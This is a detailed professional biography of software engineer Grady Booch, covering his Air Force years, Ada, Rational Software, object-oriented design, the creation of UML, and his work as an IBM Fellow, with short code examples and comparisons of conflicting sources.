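# Grady Booch: a professional biography, from Rational Software and UML to IBM Fellow

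## Air Force service, Ada and the founding of Rational

Grady Booch (born 1955) is an American software engineer. In the 1990s, he, James Rumbaugh and Ivar Jacobson created the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard set of diagrams for describing software. He was chief scientist of Rational Software, a maker of programming tools, and became an IBM Fellow (IBM's highest technical rank) in 2003, the year IBM bought Rational. Many programmers know him from textbooks, and newer readers may know him from debates about AI. In *The third golden age of software engineering*, a February 2026 interview with The Pragmatic Engineer, he responded to claims that machines would soon fully automate software engineering.

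### The software crisis and Ada

Booch entered the field during what programmers called the software crisis. The term dates from a 1968 NATO conference and referred to large software systems that arrived late, went over budget and failed in use. On the podcast Oxide and Friends in 2026, Booch said demand for software was huge and nobody could meet it quickly or reliably enough. His example was SAGE, the American Cold War air-defense network, which linked radars and computers over great distances. By some reports, he said, it occupied perhaps 30% of the software engineers in the United States.

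The US Department of Defense had good reason to worry, since it was paying for many of the largest systems of the time. David Fisher of the Institute for Defense Analyses studied the department's computing costs in 1974 and wrote up the requirements for a common programming language in 1976. (The National Academies Press' *Bibliography* on the subject lists both reports and notes that Booch's textbook cites the second.) A common language would let compilers, tools and trained people carry over from one weapon system to the next. The department commissioned one and called it Ada. A preliminary reference manual came out in the summer of 1979, and Ada became a military and national standard on February 17, 1983.

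*Software Engineering with Ada, Third Edition* (Booch, Bryan and Petersen, 1994) describes Ada as intended for large, real-time, embedded systems. An embedded computer is part of a larger machine, such as an aircraft. In a real-time system, a late answer is as bad as a wrong one. The book also argues that Ada enforces some of the good practice that older languages left to the programmer's discipline. The compiler rejects programs that break certain rules.

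### Vandenberg and the Academy

Booch could already program when he joined the Air Force. At 12 or 13 (his interviews differ), he built a simple computer out of transistors in Amarillo, Texas, and went around the town's businesses looking for computer work. A salesman at the IBM office gave him a Fortran programming manual. Booch came back a week later with a program that simulated the collision of two subatomic particles, and the salesman arranged for him to use an IBM 1130 on weekends.

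Booch chose the US Air Force Academy in Colorado Springs because it offered both computing and space. As a cadet, he wrote what he regards as his first program of industrial significance, as he said in the interview for Redgate's *Grady Booch*. He wrote it at Edwards Air Force Base, where the F-16 fighter was in development, to calculate "circular error probable", the radius of the circle around a target within which half the shots should land. He received his bachelor of science degree in 1977. Booch calls it a degree in computer science, but the biography in *Interview with Grady Booch, Chief Scientist for Rational* (2002), from the US Navy magazine CHIPS, lists it as engineering.

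The Air Force then sent Booch to Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, where he worked on the space shuttle and other projects, first as a project engineer and later as a manager of ground-support missions. The work included distributed systems, meaning programs that run on many machines at once, and Booch recalls combining data from 40 radars around the world in real time. Such a system has to process reports whenever the radars send them and keep distant machines consistent about what they are tracking. The program is also too big for one person to hold in mind. Booch's later career focused on the problem this creates, which is how to divide a program into parts that different people can write and change without breaking one another's work.

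In 1979 Booch received a master's degree in electrical engineering from the University of California, Santa Barbara, and returned to the Academy to teach. On C2 Wiki's *Grady Booch* page, former cadet Andy Moore recalls that Booch and a fellow officer, Richard Bolz, set programming projects all semester. Moore doubts that he ever sat a final exam in a computer science course there. Booch and Bolz mostly taught the structured techniques standard at the time, which break a program down into processing steps, but they also introduced some ideas about objects, which were then very new.

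Ada reached the Academy at about this time. Edward Berard, a consultant who soon wrote Ada courses of his own, says in *Be Careful With "Use Cases"* that the Department of Defense set up training at five places: West Point, the Naval Postgraduate School, Georgia Tech, Britain's National Physical Laboratory and the Air Force Academy. According to Berard, Bolz and Booch were assigned to design a week-long course at the Academy that would teach software engineering, not merely the grammar of the language. Booch similarly remembers being asked to find out how best to use Ada. He talked to leading designers of the previous generation, including Larry Constantine and Tom DeMarco.

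The two accounts give different dates for the symposium where Booch heard the call for software engineering. Berard (1989), in *Object-Oriented Design*, places it in Boston in January 1980. The later version, which is probably right, places it in late 1980, and its bibliography dates the published proceedings December 9–11.

### What an Ada package does

A week is very little time in which to teach both a language and a way of designing programs. What made it feasible was a feature of Ada called the package. Suppose that a tracking program has to hold radar reports until it can process them. In Ada a programmer might write:

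```
package Report_Queues is
   type Queue is private;
   procedure Add    (Report : in  Integer; To   : in out Queue);
   procedure Remove (Report : out Integer; From : in out Queue);
   function  Length (Of_Queue : in Queue) return Natural;
private
   type Slots is array (1 .. 100) of Integer;
   type Queue is
      record
         Held  : Slots;
         Count : Natural := 0;
      end record;
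end Report_Queues;
```

The lines above the second "private" are open to the rest of the program. Any other part may create a queue, add a report to it, remove one or ask how many are waiting. The lines below show how a queue stores its reports, in an array of 100 slots with a running count. A programmer can read those lines, but code outside the package cannot touch what they describe. If someone elsewhere writes an instruction that sets Count to zero, the compiler rejects it. (The instructions that carry out Add, Remove and Length go in a separate part, the package body.)

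In an older language such as Fortran, the array and the count might sit in shared memory that any routine could alter. If one routine stored a report without raising the count, the program could go wrong an hour later somewhere else. With the package, programmers have one place to look for the error and one place to make changes. If 100 slots turn out to be too few, the team can replace the array with a chain that grows, and leave the code that calls Add and Remove unchanged. David Parnas had named this principle "information hiding" in the early 1970s. It means concealing the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and letting other code reach them only through a stable set of operations.

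Each queue the program creates is an object in the sense Booch's later work made familiar, which is some data together with the operations allowed on it. A class is the description that objects of one kind share, and the type Queue, with its three operations, is roughly a class.

Booch used the package as a unit of design, but his students still needed a way to decide which packages a program should have. He found one in the work of Russell Abbott of California State University. Abbott advised describing a solution in a paragraph of plain English, then marking the nouns and verbs. The nouns suggest packages, and the verbs suggest the procedures and functions inside them. From the sentence "The radar adds a report to the queue, and the tracker removes the oldest one", a student gets a queue with the operations add and remove, which is most of the package above. Many people took this exercise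 for the whole method, but Berard says that Booch considered the paragraph a crutch, one of several techniques for finding objects.

### *Software Engineering with Ada*

Bolz and Booch wrote a text for the course in 1981, titled *Software Engineering With Ada*. Benjamin/Cummings published Booch's book of the same name in 1983. It had 504 pages, according to the Open Library catalog record *Software engineering with Ada* (1983), and further editions appeared in 1987 and 1994.

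Unusually for a programming textbook, the book begins with the problems Ada was meant to solve and a way of designing software, and only then introduces the language, from the top down. In the third edition, Booch and his co-authors teach mainly through five increasingly difficult design problems, from a concordance (an index of the words in a document) to an aircraft's head-up display. They wrote for programmers who already knew the basics and for managers who had to decide how to use Ada. They supplied a 40-lesson plan for a university semester and a much shorter one for program managers, which skips nearly all the detail of the language. Teachers had also used the second edition for five-day seminars and four-week intensive courses.

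Some readers were impatient with the book's slow start. Berard (1987) reports in *Ada Education and Training* that an instructor at one of the military academies rejected the book because it took too long to reach any code, and she wanted a tiny working program right away. Berard disliked her reason, and he had a point given the book's aims, because the delay was itself meant to teach. Gloster (2004), in *Software Engineering with Ada*, a review of the second edition, notes that the first Ada code appears on page 63. Gloster found the explanations of the language generally correct and easy to follow, but noticed a memory leak in one of the examples and gave the book two stars.

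Gloster's more serious objection is to the claim that Ada was object-oriented. The designs in the second edition have no inheritance (defining one class as a variation on another) and no polymorphism (letting one call do different things according to the kind of object that receives it). The criticism is fair by the usage that later prevailed. The last appendix of the third edition in effect concedes it by listing "full implementation of object-oriented run-time polymorphism" among the changes proposed for the next version of Ada. In 1983 Booch was teaching a way to divide a program into objects, in a language that supported about half of what people now mean by "object-oriented".

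### Rational

Booch's partners in the company that became Rational Software were Paul Levy and Mike Devlin, whom he describes as classmates from the Academy. The fullest account of the early days is Druke (2022), *Discussion of Rational Hardware*, slides for a talk in Denmark by the company's first director of hardware. Druke lists Levy as president, Devlin as chief technical officer and Booch as software architect. Levy and Devlin had been working at the "Blue Cube", an Air Force station in Sunnyvale, California, and often came to the office in their captain's uniforms. Arthur Rock, who had also financed Intel and Apple, provided the first money.

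Sources disagree on when this happened. The CHIPS biography says Booch was chief scientist from the company's founding "in 1980", and a short entry by the IT History Society also says he joined that year, but it is weak evidence because it gets his birth year wrong by one. Druke gives 1981, as do Taft's *IBM's Grady Booch Named IEEE-CS Computer Pioneer* (2016) and the IT History Society's *Rational Machines (Rational Software Corp.)* (2015), which names only Levy and Devlin as founders. Booch himself said on Oxide and Friends that he started the company with his two classmates in 1982, after he left the Academy.

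The best-supported founding date for the company is 1981. The easiest to rule out is 1982, because Druke became employee number 17 that January, and the company would not have hired sixteen people in a few days. Druke warns that his memory may be faulty, but people tend to remember their employee number. Booch himself may well have arrived in 1982. His course text with Bolz carries the Academy's name and the date 1981, and Moore remembers him teaching there into the early 1980s. Most likely, Levy and Devlin started the company in California in 1981, with Booch as a founder still on duty in Colorado, and he joined full time about a year later. No employment or company record among these sources confirms this. His first title is also uncertain. Druke, a colleague, remembers it as "software architect", while later biographies describe him as "chief scientist since the founding".

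Rational's first product was a computer, the R1000. The company had set out to build a programming environment for Ada, a single system in which a team could write, compile, test and keep track of a very large program. The machines of the early 1980s ran it too slowly for anyone to want to buy it, according to DDHFwiki's *Rational/R1000s400*, the project log of a Danish computer museum that owns two R1000s. So Rational designed the R1000 to run only Ada and the environment. Its processor had separate circuit boards for values and their types, each half a meter square. A "rendezvous", in which two Ada tasks running side by side meet to exchange data, is notoriously hard to implement, but the R1000 did it in a single instruction.

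Druke dates the first model to 1983 and gives its price as $1 million. *Rational R1000*, an encyclopedia article, gives 1985 as the release date, so Druke may be thinking of the first working machine. The first model had four processors, needed four minicomputers just to handle input and output, and was so heavy that Druke and Devlin could barely tip it for the safety test. Lockheed was an early customer, and the Danish aerospace manufacturer Terma owned at least one of the later models. Buyers got tools that programmers now take for granted, such as version control and a compiler that reprocessed only the parts of a program that had changed.

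Three smaller models followed, the last in 1990. The R1000's successor, Rational Apex, was a programming environment sold as software, and with it the company moved from building computers to making tools. Druke credits the R1000's boards to specific engineers, and Booch is not among them. His known work from the company's first years is mostly published writing: articles on design, the textbook, and an advice column that he wrote for the journal *Ada Letters* until the end of 1984.

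## From object-oriented design to the Unified Modeling Language

In the spring of 1982, *Ada Letters* printed Booch's paper "Object Oriented Design", one of three he published within about nine months on his new way of designing programs. Booch mostly deserves credit for originating the term, as his biographies often say, but they give him too much credit when they say he also originated the practice.

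### Who originated object-oriented design

According to Berard, Alan Kay, one of the designers of the Smalltalk language at Xerox, coined the terms "object-oriented" and "object-oriented programming" around 1970. Classes and objects had first appeared in Simula, a language that Ole-Johan Dahl and Kristen Nygaard developed in Oslo in the 1960s for writing simulations. *An Overview of Object Oriented Design* (Vienneau, 1991), a report for the US military, calls Simula "a solution in search of a problem". Few people saw at the time that classes could help organize any large program.

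Parnas gave a reason to organize programs this way. In 1972 he divided a small program that builds a keyword index into modules in two ways. In the first version, each module carried out one step: reading, rotating, sorting or printing the lines. In the second, each module managed one data structure. Vienneau explains that a later change usually affects only a couple of modules in the second version but can spread through the program in the first.

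Booch combined these ideas with Abbott's nouns and verbs, and drew on the iAPX 432, an Intel processor built around objects. In 1989, Berard wrote that Booch "slightly formalized" Abbott's approach and named it object-oriented design. Berard was more generous in a later essay, though he taught competing courses and so had little reason to flatter Booch. He wrote that the early papers mattered because Booch treated objects as a way to organize a project, when most people saw them as a style of coding. Smalltalk programmers mostly divided up a problem by intuition, while Booch wanted steps that a team could follow.

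Booch was probably the first to publish a design method under the name "object-oriented design", though someone may have used the phrase earlier somewhere less visible. He did not invent the ideas behind it. In his textbook *Object-Oriented Analysis and Design with Applications*, Booch (1994) credits Simula, Smalltalk, Parnas and many others, and says that none of the principles is new by itself.

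Programmers at first resisted the method because they disliked having to write a paragraph of English, and some wanted diagrams or mathematics instead. Booch revised it in "Object-Oriented Development", a 1986 paper in *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering*. Vienneau lists five steps in the revised method: identify the objects, identify their operations, decide which objects can see which others, define the interfaces, and implement each object. By then, engineers at NASA's Goddard center and the French company CiSi were developing their own versions. The first OOPSLA, a conference on object-oriented programming, also took place in 1986, and by 1988 it was the third-largest technical conference run by the Association for Computing Machinery.

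His definitions also became stricter. In the 1994 book, a program without inheritance is "distinctly not object-oriented", and Ada is "object-based". Booch still recommended object-oriented design for both object-based and object-oriented languages.

### The Booch method

Booch published his full method in *Object-Oriented Design with Applications* (1991) and revised it in the 1994 edition, which added "analysis" to the title. The Booch method consists of a notation, which is a set of diagrams, and a process for deciding what to put in them. His running example is an automated greenhouse that grows crops in a nutrient solution instead of soil.

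The small cycle, which Booch calls the micro process, is the daily work of one developer or a few. It has four steps.

1. **Identify the classes and objects.** The developers talk through what should happen on a cold night and list the things involved: a temperature sensor, a heater and a controller. They record the names in a data dictionary.
2. **Decide what each one means.** A sensor knows the temperature at one place and reports it when asked. A heater can turn on, turn off and report whether it is running. Booch deliberately does not make the heater responsible for holding a steady temperature. He gives that job to another object, so that the heater stays simple.
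3. **Identify the relationships.** The controller has a heater and uses a sensor. A heater and a cooler are both kinds of actuator (a device that acts on the greenhouse), so they can inherit the same operations for starting up and shutting down.
4. **Specify the interfaces, then the implementation.** The developers write down the operations that other objects may call, and only then the code behind them.

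In C++, the language of the 1994 edition, a much simplified controller might run this once a minute, with temperatures in degrees Fahrenheit:

```
void Controller::check() {
    float t = sensor.currentTemperature();
    if (t < 65) heater.turnOn();
    if (t > 68) heater.turnOff();
}
```

The heater comes on when the temperature falls below 65 degrees, runs until it passes 68, and then stays off until it falls below 65 again. Without that gap, the heater could switch on and off every minute around a single temperature.

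This code does not depend on how a command reaches the heater. In Booch's version, the heater object sends a message down a serial cable to a relay that controls the power. If the engineers change the wiring, they rewrite the heater class's implementation but don't change the controller. Writing that implementation also reveals the need for a new class, the serial port, and the developers repeat the cycle at a lower level.

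They may also have to go back a step. Suppose they decide that the sensor should raise the alarm itself when the air gets too cold, instead of reporting only when queried. The sensor then has a new responsibility and needs a way to reach the controller, so both its meaning and its relationships change. Booch admits that, apart from trivial cases, he never got a class exactly right the first time.

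The large cycle, or macro process, covers the whole project and has five phases. In conceptualization, the team establishes the core requirements, perhaps by building a rough prototype that heats one greenhouse. In analysis, it works out with the growers what the system should do. In design, it settles the architecture, including what each computer does. Booch's greenhouses have a network of four computers, one of them at the gardener's workstation. In evolution, the team produces a series of working versions, which might begin with heating and add lights and nutrients later. In maintenance, it makes changes after delivery.

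*The OO Development Process*, a set of notes by the software consultancy Atomic Object, describes the large cycle as management that good teams already practiced and finds the small one more interesting. Booch compares the large cycle to the traditional "waterfall", in which a project finishes each phase before starting the next, and the small one to a spiral of repeated attempts. He wanted managers to have a schedule they could check without forcing designers to pretend that they think sequentially. He quotes Parnas and Paul Clements, who argued that nobody designs software in a perfectly rational order but that it is useful to "fake it".

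### Clouds and six diagrams

The best-known feature of Booch's notation is the cloud with a dashed outline that he drew for each class. He took the shape from Intel's documents on the iAPX 432. The cloud suggests that an abstraction may not have simple edges, and the dashes are a reminder that programs usually act on objects, not on the class itself. He thought rectangles were overused, but he allowed them for people drawing by hand.

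One diagram cannot show everything about a large system, so Booch used six kinds. All six are views of the same model and must be consistent with one another.

| Booch diagram | What it could show in the greenhouse | Closest diagram in early UML |
|---|---|---|
| Class | The controller has one heater, and a heater is a kind of actuator | Class |
| Object | A particular controller asks sensor 1 for a reading and turns on heater 1 | Object and collaboration |
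| State transition | Heating starts when the air is too cold, but only if the heater has been off for five minutes | Statechart |
| Interaction | The same messages as in the object diagram, in order down the page | Sequence |
| Module | Which files contain the code for the heater and controller | Component |
| Process | Which computer runs the heating program | Deployment |

Keeping six views consistent by hand is tedious, and Rational sold a program called Rational Rose to do it. If one diagram shows the controller sending "turn on" to the heater, such a tool can check that the heater class has that operation. Booch did not expect software to identify when a team needed a new class. He also warned that tools help bad designers produce "ghastly designs" much faster.

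Booch did not want people to use the whole notation on every project. A colleague called the subset that covered most work "Booch Lite". Booch wrote that rough sketches might be enough for a skilled team working closely together, but that developers separated by distance, time or a contract would need more detail.

### Three methods become one language

In the preface to the 1994 edition, Booch lists thirteen other people or teams with their own methods. In *A Brief History of the Object-Oriented Approach*, Capretz attributes the large number of methods to the sharp rise in demand for object-oriented software in the 1990s. Many of the methods expressed similar ideas with different symbols, so an engineer who changed employers might have to learn a new way to draw a class.

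The two rivals who mattered most for Booch were James Rumbaugh and Ivar Jacobson. Rumbaugh worked at General Electric, where he and his colleagues had developed the object-modeling technique (OMT). OMT, which drew classes as rectangles, was particularly good at describing the information in a system and how its parts relate. Jacobson, a Swedish engineer, had presented his ideas on large real-time systems at OOPSLA in 1986. A year later he introduced a method named Objectory and its main tool, the use case, which describes step by step how someone uses a system to complete a task. In the greenhouse, one use case might begin when a gardener sets the temperature for a crop and end when the system confirms it, with a branch for a broken heater.

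The merger of notations began before the three men worked together. In the 1994 edition, Booch called his notation "unified" and said he had removed cosmetic differences between it and Rumbaugh's and Jacobson's notations wherever possible. He agreed with Rumbaugh that their methods were more similar than different. He also put the notation and process in the public domain, which made it easier for other companies to adopt them.

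Rational hired Rumbaugh in 1994 and gained Jacobson in 1995, when it bought his company, Objectory. Version 0.8 of Booch and Rumbaugh's draft "Unified Method" was shown at OOPSLA '95 in Austin, Texas, that October. Berard found the prospect of adding use cases amusing, because programmers had once complained about Booch's informal paragraphs of English, and now short descriptions in plain language were fashionable. He wrote that Booch would "have come full circle" if the Unified Method adopted use cases, which it did.

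By 1996 the three had narrowed their aim from a development method to a modeling language. Companies could then agree on what a diagram meant and still run their projects as they liked. Much of the advice on process went into a separate Rational product, the Rational Unified Process.

### The greenhouse in UML

Redrawing the greenhouse in UML does not change a line of the program. Most of the differences are in the symbols.

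| Part of the design | Booch notation, 1994 | UML |
|---|---|---|
| The class Heater | Dashed cloud | Solid rectangle, with compartments for name, data and operations |
| The controller has a heater | Line with a filled circle at the controller | Line with a diamond at the controller |
| The controller uses a sensor | Line with an open circle at the controller | Dashed arrow from controller to sensor |
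| A heater is a kind of actuator | Plain arrow to the actuator | Arrow with a hollow triangular head |
| Actuator is only a general class, with no objects of its own | Letter A inside a triangle | Class name in italics |

UML also has diagrams that Booch's method lacked. A use case diagram would show the gardener as a stick figure, connected to ovals for tasks such as "set temperature". An activity diagram, much like a flowchart, could show the steps for dealing with a broken heater. The designer can also attach precise rules to a class, for example that heating must start at a lower temperature than it stops at.

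### From Rational's draft to a standard

Rational's competitors would have found it hard to accept a notation that Rational owned. In 1996 Rational organized a consortium, the UML Partners, to complete the language and propose it to the Object Management Group (OMG), an industry body that sets software standards. Its members included Hewlett-Packard, Digital Equipment Corporation and Microsoft. Booch, Rumbaugh and Jacobson led the technical work, and the partners submitted UML 1.0 in January 1997.

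The meanings of that draft's symbols still needed work. For instance, two companies could draw the same diagram of a controller that "has" a heater, yet build tools that differed on whether deleting the controller from the program also deleted the heater, or whether two controllers could share one heater. In the same month, the partners set up a semantics task force under Cris Kobryn, with Ed Eykholt as administrator. It worked on the definitions and on fitting UML together with other standards. The result was UML 1.1, which the partners submitted in August 1997 and the OMG adopted that November.

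The IEEE Computer Society gave Booch its 2016 Computer Pioneer Award for the modeling work that led to UML. He was one of the language's three main designers, with Rumbaugh and Jacobson. Booch's influence is clearest in the diagrams that show how objects exchange messages and how a program maps onto files and computers. UML's packages, which group related classes, also closely resemble the "class categories" in his book. Rumbaugh's influence is strongest in the class diagram, the part of UML that most programmers recognize, and Jacobson contributed use cases.

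Much of the rest of UML came from people outside Rational. Its state diagrams derive from David Harel's statecharts, which Booch had already adopted and credited. IBM contributed the Object Constraint Language, the notation for precise rules. Kobryn's group turned a proposal from one company and its partners into a specification that other toolmakers could implement. Short biographies of Booch usually omit the group's work.

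The International Organization for Standardization published UML as a standard in 2005, but the text was already out of date. It described a version from the 1.4 series, and that same year the OMG replaced version 1.5 with UML 2.0, a major revision.

### The books

Most programmers learned about these ideas from books. The 1994 edition of Booch's design textbook reached its fifteenth printing in December 1998, after UML had officially replaced the notation it used. The book's range was probably part of its appeal. Booch followed the chapters on method with five long examples, including one from artificial intelligence and one from command and control, because he thought small examples proved little about large systems. *Object Solutions* (1995) gives managers practical advice on running an object-oriented project.

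In 1999 Booch, Rumbaugh and Jacobson published three books together. Booch was lead author of *The Unified Modeling Language User Guide*, a tutorial, Rumbaugh of the *Reference Manual*, and Jacobson of *The Unified Software Development Process*. Second editions of the two books on UML followed in 2004 and 2005. In 2007 Booch and five co-authors published a third edition of his own textbook, *Object-oriented analysis and design with applications*, which used UML throughout.

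### Criticism and actual use

Critics have mainly complained that UML is too large and too imprecise. Booch's method had six kinds of diagram, the first UML standard had nine and UML 2 has fourteen. Jacobson himself has said that the language's size makes it harder to learn. Despite the task force's efforts, researchers also found passages in the standards that were ambiguous or contradicted each other. Symbols need exact definitions when diagrams are used to generate programs, though not when they are only sketches. Closing gaps in the definitions usually means adding more of them, which makes the language larger.

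Developers seem to have used UML much less than its status as a standard suggests. In a 2014 study of sketches and diagrams, Sebastian Baltes and Stephan Diehl found that developers mostly drew informal pictures, often by hand, although many borrowed elements of UML. Microsoft removed UML support from its programming environment Visual Studio in 2016 because so few customers used it. UML lasted better as a shared set of symbols than as a complete language that teams followed strictly. Systems engineers also used UML as the basis for SysML, a modeling language that covers hardware as well as software.

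Booch has partly accepted the criticism. In later interviews he has said that he meant UML to help people reason about a design, and that the people behind later versions were wrong to try to turn it into a programming language. His earlier writing supports his account of UML's original purpose. In 1994, before UML existed, he told readers that a notation was "not an end in itself" and advised them to use only as much of it as they needed.

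But the same chapter weakens his defense. In it, Booch explains that some of the finer detail in his notation exists to help tools generate code from diagrams and diagrams from code, and Rational sold Rose partly on its ability to do both. UML 2.0 went much further in a direction that Booch and his company had helped to set.

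## IBM Fellow and chief scientist for software engineering

On December 6, 2002, IBM and Rational announced that IBM would buy Rational for about $2.1 billion in cash, or $10.50 a share. The total price was roughly three times Rational's annual revenue. Taft (2002) noted in *IBM Acquires Rational* that it was IBM's largest purchase of a software company since Lotus in 1995.

### What IBM wanted from Rational

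IBM already sold databases and middleware, the software that lets separate applications exchange data, and wanted to add a full set of tools for software developers. Rational could supply one because it had used the profits from Rose, its diagramming program, to buy other toolmakers. One of them was Pure Atria, run by Reed Hastings, who later co-founded Netflix. By 2002 Rational had more than 3,400 employees and estimated that over 600,000 developers used its products. In the joint announcement, IBM (2002) also stressed that the tools worked with rival platforms, including Microsoft's. The announcement says Rational was founded in 1981, which supports the date most sources prefer.

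Rational's shareholders approved the sale on January 22, 2003. According to *IBM Completes Rational Acquisition* (Taft, 2003), the deal became official after the stock market closed on February 20 and IBM announced it the next morning, which is why sources differ by a day on the closing date. Rational became the fifth brand in IBM's software group, and Mike Devlin stayed on to run it.

Many of Rational's longtime employees left rather than work for IBM, and some went to Microsoft to build competing tools. A year later Steve Mills, the head of IBM's software group, said the purchase had paid off "tremendously" and that Rational had been struggling before it, as Taft (2004) reported in *IBM-Rational Merger Pays Off*. Mills was not a neutral judge of the deal, because he had championed it.

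### The rank of Fellow

IBM made Booch a Fellow in 2003. IBM awards the rank for long technical achievement, and it lets senior engineers and scientists rise without becoming managers. IBM (2026) counts 341 Fellows since 1963, of whom 74 were active in March 2026. Five of the 341 have won Nobel Prizes and six the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. The other four Fellows named in 2003 included Donald Chamberlin, who co-designed SQL, the standard language for querying databases.

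Booch compares the position to university tenure because the company trusts Fellows to choose worthwhile problems and gives them the freedom to work on them. His business card once described him as a "free radical", until upper management objected. He told this story in a 2024 interview with The Pragmatic Engineer, available as a machine transcript in Coconote's *Insights on Software Engineering Evolution*.

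In the same interview he said that IBM made him a Fellow immediately, which "had never happened before". His claim to be the first is hard to confirm, but the speed was certainly unusual. Irene Greif, who came to IBM with Lotus in 1995, became a Fellow in 1999.

### Bill Gates's offer

By Booch's account, Bill Gates phoned a couple of months after the sale and asked him to visit. The two had worked together before, including in 2002, when Booch demonstrated a Rational product during Gates's speech at the launch of Visual Studio .NET. Their meeting at Microsoft was scheduled for half an hour but lasted two hours. Gates confided that he planned to step back from the company and offered Booch his own job as chief architect.

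Booch met the executives who reported to Gates and found that the Office and Windows groups could not stand each other. Steve Ballmer never met him, which Booch took as a warning. He told Gates that Microsoft was "profoundly dysfunctional", that he was not the person to fix it, and that accepting the offer would end badly for both of them.

The story predates these recent interviews. Taft (2008), in *If Not Ray, Who?*, cited unnamed sources who said Gates had pursued Booch in 2003 for the post of chief software architect. Booch would not talk about it then, and Microsoft had not responded by publication. The post went to Ray Ozzie in 2006. Taft's sources also thought Microsoft needed an outsider to deal with tensions between groups such as Office and Windows, which fits Booch's explanation for saying no.

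Booch remembers Gates as chief executive, but Ballmer had held that job since 2000. In the 2024 interview, Booch called the position "chief architect for enterprise", which sounds narrower than Gates's own role, but on Oxide and Friends in 2026 he called it "chief architect". He also says Microsoft bid for Rational, whereas Taft writes that Microsoft looked at the company and decided not to buy it. Gates very likely did offer Booch a senior architecture job. It is less certain that the job covered all of Gates's technical role, since Taft's sources may have heard the story from Booch.

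### The move to IBM Research

Booch stayed with the Rational division as its chief scientist. He moved to IBM Research five years later, though he recalls moving "quickly" because his employers realized that he worried about the next five to ten years and not the next quarter. He left Rational on March 18, 2008, according to a biography published by SIGAda, the Association for Computing Machinery's group for Ada users, and became chief scientist for software engineering at IBM Research.

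One of his early research projects there was an attempt to find design patterns automatically in old programs. A design pattern is a known solution to a recurring design problem. The Strategy pattern lets a program swap one way of doing a job for another, while the State pattern lets an object behave differently as its situation changes. The two can look the same in code, because in both, one object hands work to another that the program can replace. They differ in what the programmer intended, which the code may not show. Booch says the project "never went anywhere because it was a hard problem".

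As a consultant, he met the same difficulty. Customers with architectural problems had him "parachuted in", and he worked on pacemakers, subways, medical scanners and banking systems. At the US Internal Revenue Service, some code dated from the 1960s and was written in assembly language, which is close to the machine's own instructions. It ran on emulators, programs that imitate an older computer, stacked on other emulators. Some tax rules existed in working form only in that code, and the government kept making new ones. Before anyone could replace a routine, they had to work out which instructions carried out tax law and which were there only to suit a computer that no longer existed.

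Booch also studied how teams work together remotely. In 2003 he and Alan Brown, a colleague at Rational, published a long chapter on "collaborative development environments", shared online workspaces where everyone on a project can discuss it, exchange files and see its history. They wanted to reduce the small frictions that take up developers' time, such as setting up a workspace or finding out why a colleague made a change. Sites such as GitHub later made many of these features common.

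### The Handbook of Software Architecture

Booch's most ambitious project at IBM was a reference work on software architecture, meaning the design decisions about a system's parts and their connections that are hard to change later. He often says that "the code is not the whole truth" about a system. Much of the other information, including the reasons for the design, is in developers' heads or internal documents.

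Booch (2006), in *On Architecture*, compared software architecture to astronomy before Johannes Kepler. Kepler could work out his laws of planetary motion because Tycho Brahe had catalogued the movements of the planets in detail. Chemical and electrical engineers had handbooks of proven designs, but software architects did not. Booch planned to record the architecture of 100 systems so that readers could compare them and pick out the patterns that worked. He admitted that he also selfishly wanted to know how people had built them.

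Booch limited himself to systems in use at the time and spread his choices over about twenty fields, from games to military systems. Where several systems had similar architectures, he chose the one whose documents were easiest to get. He chose a few for their beauty. He called the final selection "somewhat arbitrary and capricious".

For each system he planned to describe its surroundings, the team and tools that produced it, and its design from several viewpoints. He took the viewpoints from Philippe Kruchten, a Rational colleague whose "4+1" model grew out of work on Canadian air traffic control. Applied to the automated greenhouse in Booch's textbook, the model would work like this:

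- The logical view shows the controller, the sensors and the heaters, and how they relate.
- The development view shows how programmers have divided the code into files and packages.
- The process view shows what runs at the same time, such as temperature checks and the gardener's display.
- The physical view shows which of the four computers runs each program.
- The "plus one" is a set of scenarios, such as a gardener changing the temperature for a crop, that test whether the other four views fit together.

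Progress was slow. Booch began sketching the project around 2003, and a blogger at Microsoft found "little content yet" on its website in 2004. In 2006 Booch expected to need another two or three years. By 2008 the site had a gallery of diagrams from 47 systems, including a pacemaker and Google's search engine.

Two researchers outside the project, Harrison and Avgeriou (2008), used the gallery for *Analysis of Architecture Pattern Usage in Legacy System Architecture Documentation*. They searched all 47 sets of diagrams for known architectural patterns, and checked further documents for 37 of them. Every system had at least one pattern, and the average was a little over two. The most common, in 18 systems, was layers, in which each part of a program relies on the services of the part below it. Six systems combined layers with a "broker", a component that passes requests between programs on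 different machines. The researchers pointed out that designers need to know about such combinations, because two patterns that each slow a program down a little may slow it badly together.

Booch had hoped for this kind of comparison, but he chose the systems partly for their beauty and ease of access, so the collection cannot show how common a pattern is in software generally. The diagrams in his gallery were also less uniform than he had planned. They all used boxes and lines, but each had its own rules for what these meant. UML, which Booch helped create, was supposed to end that practice.

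Booch has not published the finished handbook. Its website still exists, with sections for concepts, patterns and systems, but in 2026 the only posts on its front page were three placeholders for header images. He probably set himself too large a task. Companies had little reason to hand over internal documents, and new systems appeared faster than one person could describe them.

### The column and two founding groups

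The handbook gave Booch material for "On Architecture", a column he started in the magazine *IEEE Software* in 2006. The column soon covered more than the handbook, and the magazine's publisher also released it as audio. In *Back to the Future* (Booch, 2008), he argued that 25 years of better tools had not removed the need to think carefully about design. *Facing Future* (Booch, 2012) is about the point when a successful system has grown so much that adding good developers no longer helps. The column was still running in 2016.

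Booch's standard biography also calls him a founding member of the Hillside Group and the Agile Alliance. The Hillside Group grew out of a retreat for people interested in software patterns, which he and the programmer Kent Beck sponsored in the Colorado mountains in August 1993. The group went on to run the main conferences on the subject.

The Agile Alliance promotes development in short cycles with frequent feedback from customers. It formed after seventeen programmers signed the "Agile Manifesto" in February 2001. Booch is described as a founding member of the Alliance, but he neither co-wrote nor signed the manifesto. His textbooks had recommended building software in a series of working versions well before then, but they also called for more diagrams than many agile programmers would accept.

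### Preserving the history of software

Booch left older programs out of the handbook because the Computer History Museum in California was already working to preserve them. He was a trustee of the museum for about a decade and personally urged companies and programmers to save old source code before it disappeared. Without the source code and design documents, historians cannot see how an old computer's programs worked.

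He also recorded oral histories. The best documented is his interview with John Backus, who led the IBM team that created Fortran and was in the first class of IBM Fellows. Booch brought the Fortran manual that the IBM salesman in Amarillo had given him as a boy, and Backus signed it. Backus died a few months later, in March 2007. Biographies also credit Booch with oral histories of Fred Brooks, who wrote *The Mythical Man-Month*, and Linus Torvalds, who created Linux.

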